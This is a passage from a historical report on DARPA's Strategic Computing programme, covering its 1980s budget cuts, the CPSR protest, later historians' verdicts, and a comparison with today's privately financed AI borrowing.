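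SDI hurt SC most through the budget. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts. He exempted SDI and military personnel, so the rest of the Defense Department absorbed their share. DARPA's technical offices lost $121 million, 62 per cent of it from the two offices that ran most of the agency's computing research. The administration had requested $142 million for SC in fiscal 1986, but the programme received $116 million, and Congress reserved $12 million of that for a computing centre at Syracuse University. DARPA's leaders also took money from computing for projects they preferred, including armoured warfare.

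Much like Congress, CPSR had read the 1983 plan as a description of what DARPA was going to build. Some of its members doubted the technology, and Severo Ornstein, one of its leading figures, said AI had been "full of false promises and hype". They could still fear its military use, since a weapon that does not work properly can be dangerous. But the autonomous weapons did not appear, and the protest raised SC's standing in the Pentagon.

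Even the plan's technical reasons may have been partly for show. DARPA justified gallium arsenide chips by their resistance to nuclear radiation, but Alic writes that most observers saw a bureaucratic reason, since the Defense Department had given another programme a near-monopoly on silicon research. The 1984 budget, which gave AI a small share, was a better guide than the plan to what DARPA was doing.

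### How later writers have used the history

Alic thinks it is misleading to call SC a failure. He argues that its aims were too varied for a single measure, and that 2003 was too early to judge because new military systems take 15 to 20 years to reach the field. He did find few civilian benefits, and about 90 per cent of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors. He also complains that the historians never state a plain verdict. They do state two, that SC failed for lack of connection and that it probably spent its money well, but they leave the reader to reconcile them.

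Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* gives a more favorable account of Cooper, presenting him as someone who knew the research was uncertain and made the kind of pitch that a larger computing budget required. That seems fair for a request of this size, although DARPA's network research went ahead without such a pitch.

Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026) treat SC as a model in *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing*, where they urge computer scientists to set themselves goals as ambitious as the moon landing. They cite Roland and Shiman's book and credit SC with the framework for later advances, including self-driving vehicles and language understanding, but they leave out the book's verdict that SC failed. They also go directly from SC to DARPA's driverless-vehicle contests of 2004 and 2007 without showing how SC contributed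 to the later teams' work. It probably did contribute, since Carnegie Mellon University continued the vehicle research it had begun under SC. Regli and colleagues also ask that progress towards a grand challenge be measurable, a condition SC met in 1983, although Congress never asked for the measurements.

Slayton's (2020) history of military computing, *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, bears on CPSR's fears, although it does not discuss SC. She describes a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia that ran for days, although its designers had expected it to run for only a few hours at a time. In February 1991, during the same war in which DART proved useful, a timing error in the battery's software made it miss an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. CPSR overestimated how soon the military would have intelligent weapons, but its warning about software errors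 did not depend on intelligent machines.

### Public money then, private capital now

The comparison with present-day AI is this report's, not Roland and Shiman's, and covers only financing, since AI now does much of what SC promised. SC spent $1 billion of public money over ten years, perhaps $3 billion at today's prices. Most of the money for AI now comes from private investors and lenders. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 alone. That is roughly a hundred times SC's entire cost at today's prices.

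Private lenders can demand accounts and charge more when they lose confidence, a discipline DARPA never faced. But lenders want to know whether a company can repay them, and it may do so without keeping its promises about the technology. A post-mortem ordered by Congress would not normally cover those promises either. The public still carries some of the risk. When SC fell short, taxpayers lost no more than Congress had appropriated, whereas the Bank of England warns that borrowing on the present scale makes the whole financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.
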